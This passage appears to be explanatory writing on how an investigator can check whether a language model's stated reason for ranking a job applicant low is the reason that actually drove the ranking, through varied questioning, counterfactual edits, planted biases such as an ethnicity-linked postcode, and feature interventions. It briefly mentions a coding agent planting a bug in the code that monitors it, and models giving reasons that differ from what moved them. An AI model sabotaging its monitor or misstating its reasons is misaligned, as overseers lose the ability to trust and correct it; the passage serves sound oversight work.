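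A stated commitment may still help Herbert predict later decisions, as Peters says a colleague's does. The note stays in the model's input for the rest of the conversation, so it can influence how the model treats the next applicant. If Herbert starts a new conversation without the note, the commitment does not carry over.

### Accepting or rejecting a stated reason

Before looking for a reason, an investigator should consider that the model may have made a mistake. *Why did my model do that?* discusses a coding agent that puts a bug into the code that monitors it. Language models often do odd things because they are confused, so the bug may be a mistake even though it looks like sabotage, and the two need different remedies. In April's case, Herbert should first check that the model read the right file.

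He can then take these steps:

1. Ask for the reason several times, in neutral wordings that don't suggest an answer. If the model gives a different reason each time, he shouldn't accept any of them yet.
2. Undercut the stated reason and leave everything else alone. The five-year contract does this for April. If her rank stays the same, he should check whether another consideration was enough by itself before rejecting the stated reason.
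3. Plant the considerations most likely to have swayed the model without its saying so, such as a manager's preference or a postcode associated with one ethnic group. If one of them changes the ranking and the notes don't mention it, he should check whether it was in April's original file.
4. Change the situation so that the stated reason should matter less. Ranking April for a six-month post would do this.
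5. Test all this on the real ranking task, and not by asking the model what it would do. If its rankings conflict with what it says, he can look for signs that an overridden judgement still has some pull.
6. If an engineer has access to the network, ask her to alter the internal feature for early departure and see whether the rank changes as the note implies.

If April's rank rises with the contract, early departure stops mattering for the short post, and none of the planted considerations explains the original result, Herbert can accept that the model ranked her low for the reason it gave, at least for decisions like this one. If the contract makes no difference and he finds no second reason that was enough by itself to explain the low rank, he should reject the note's explanation. If the results are mixed, or he hasn't run the tests, he can still tell April what reason the model stated,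 but he shouldn't tell her that the model acted on it.
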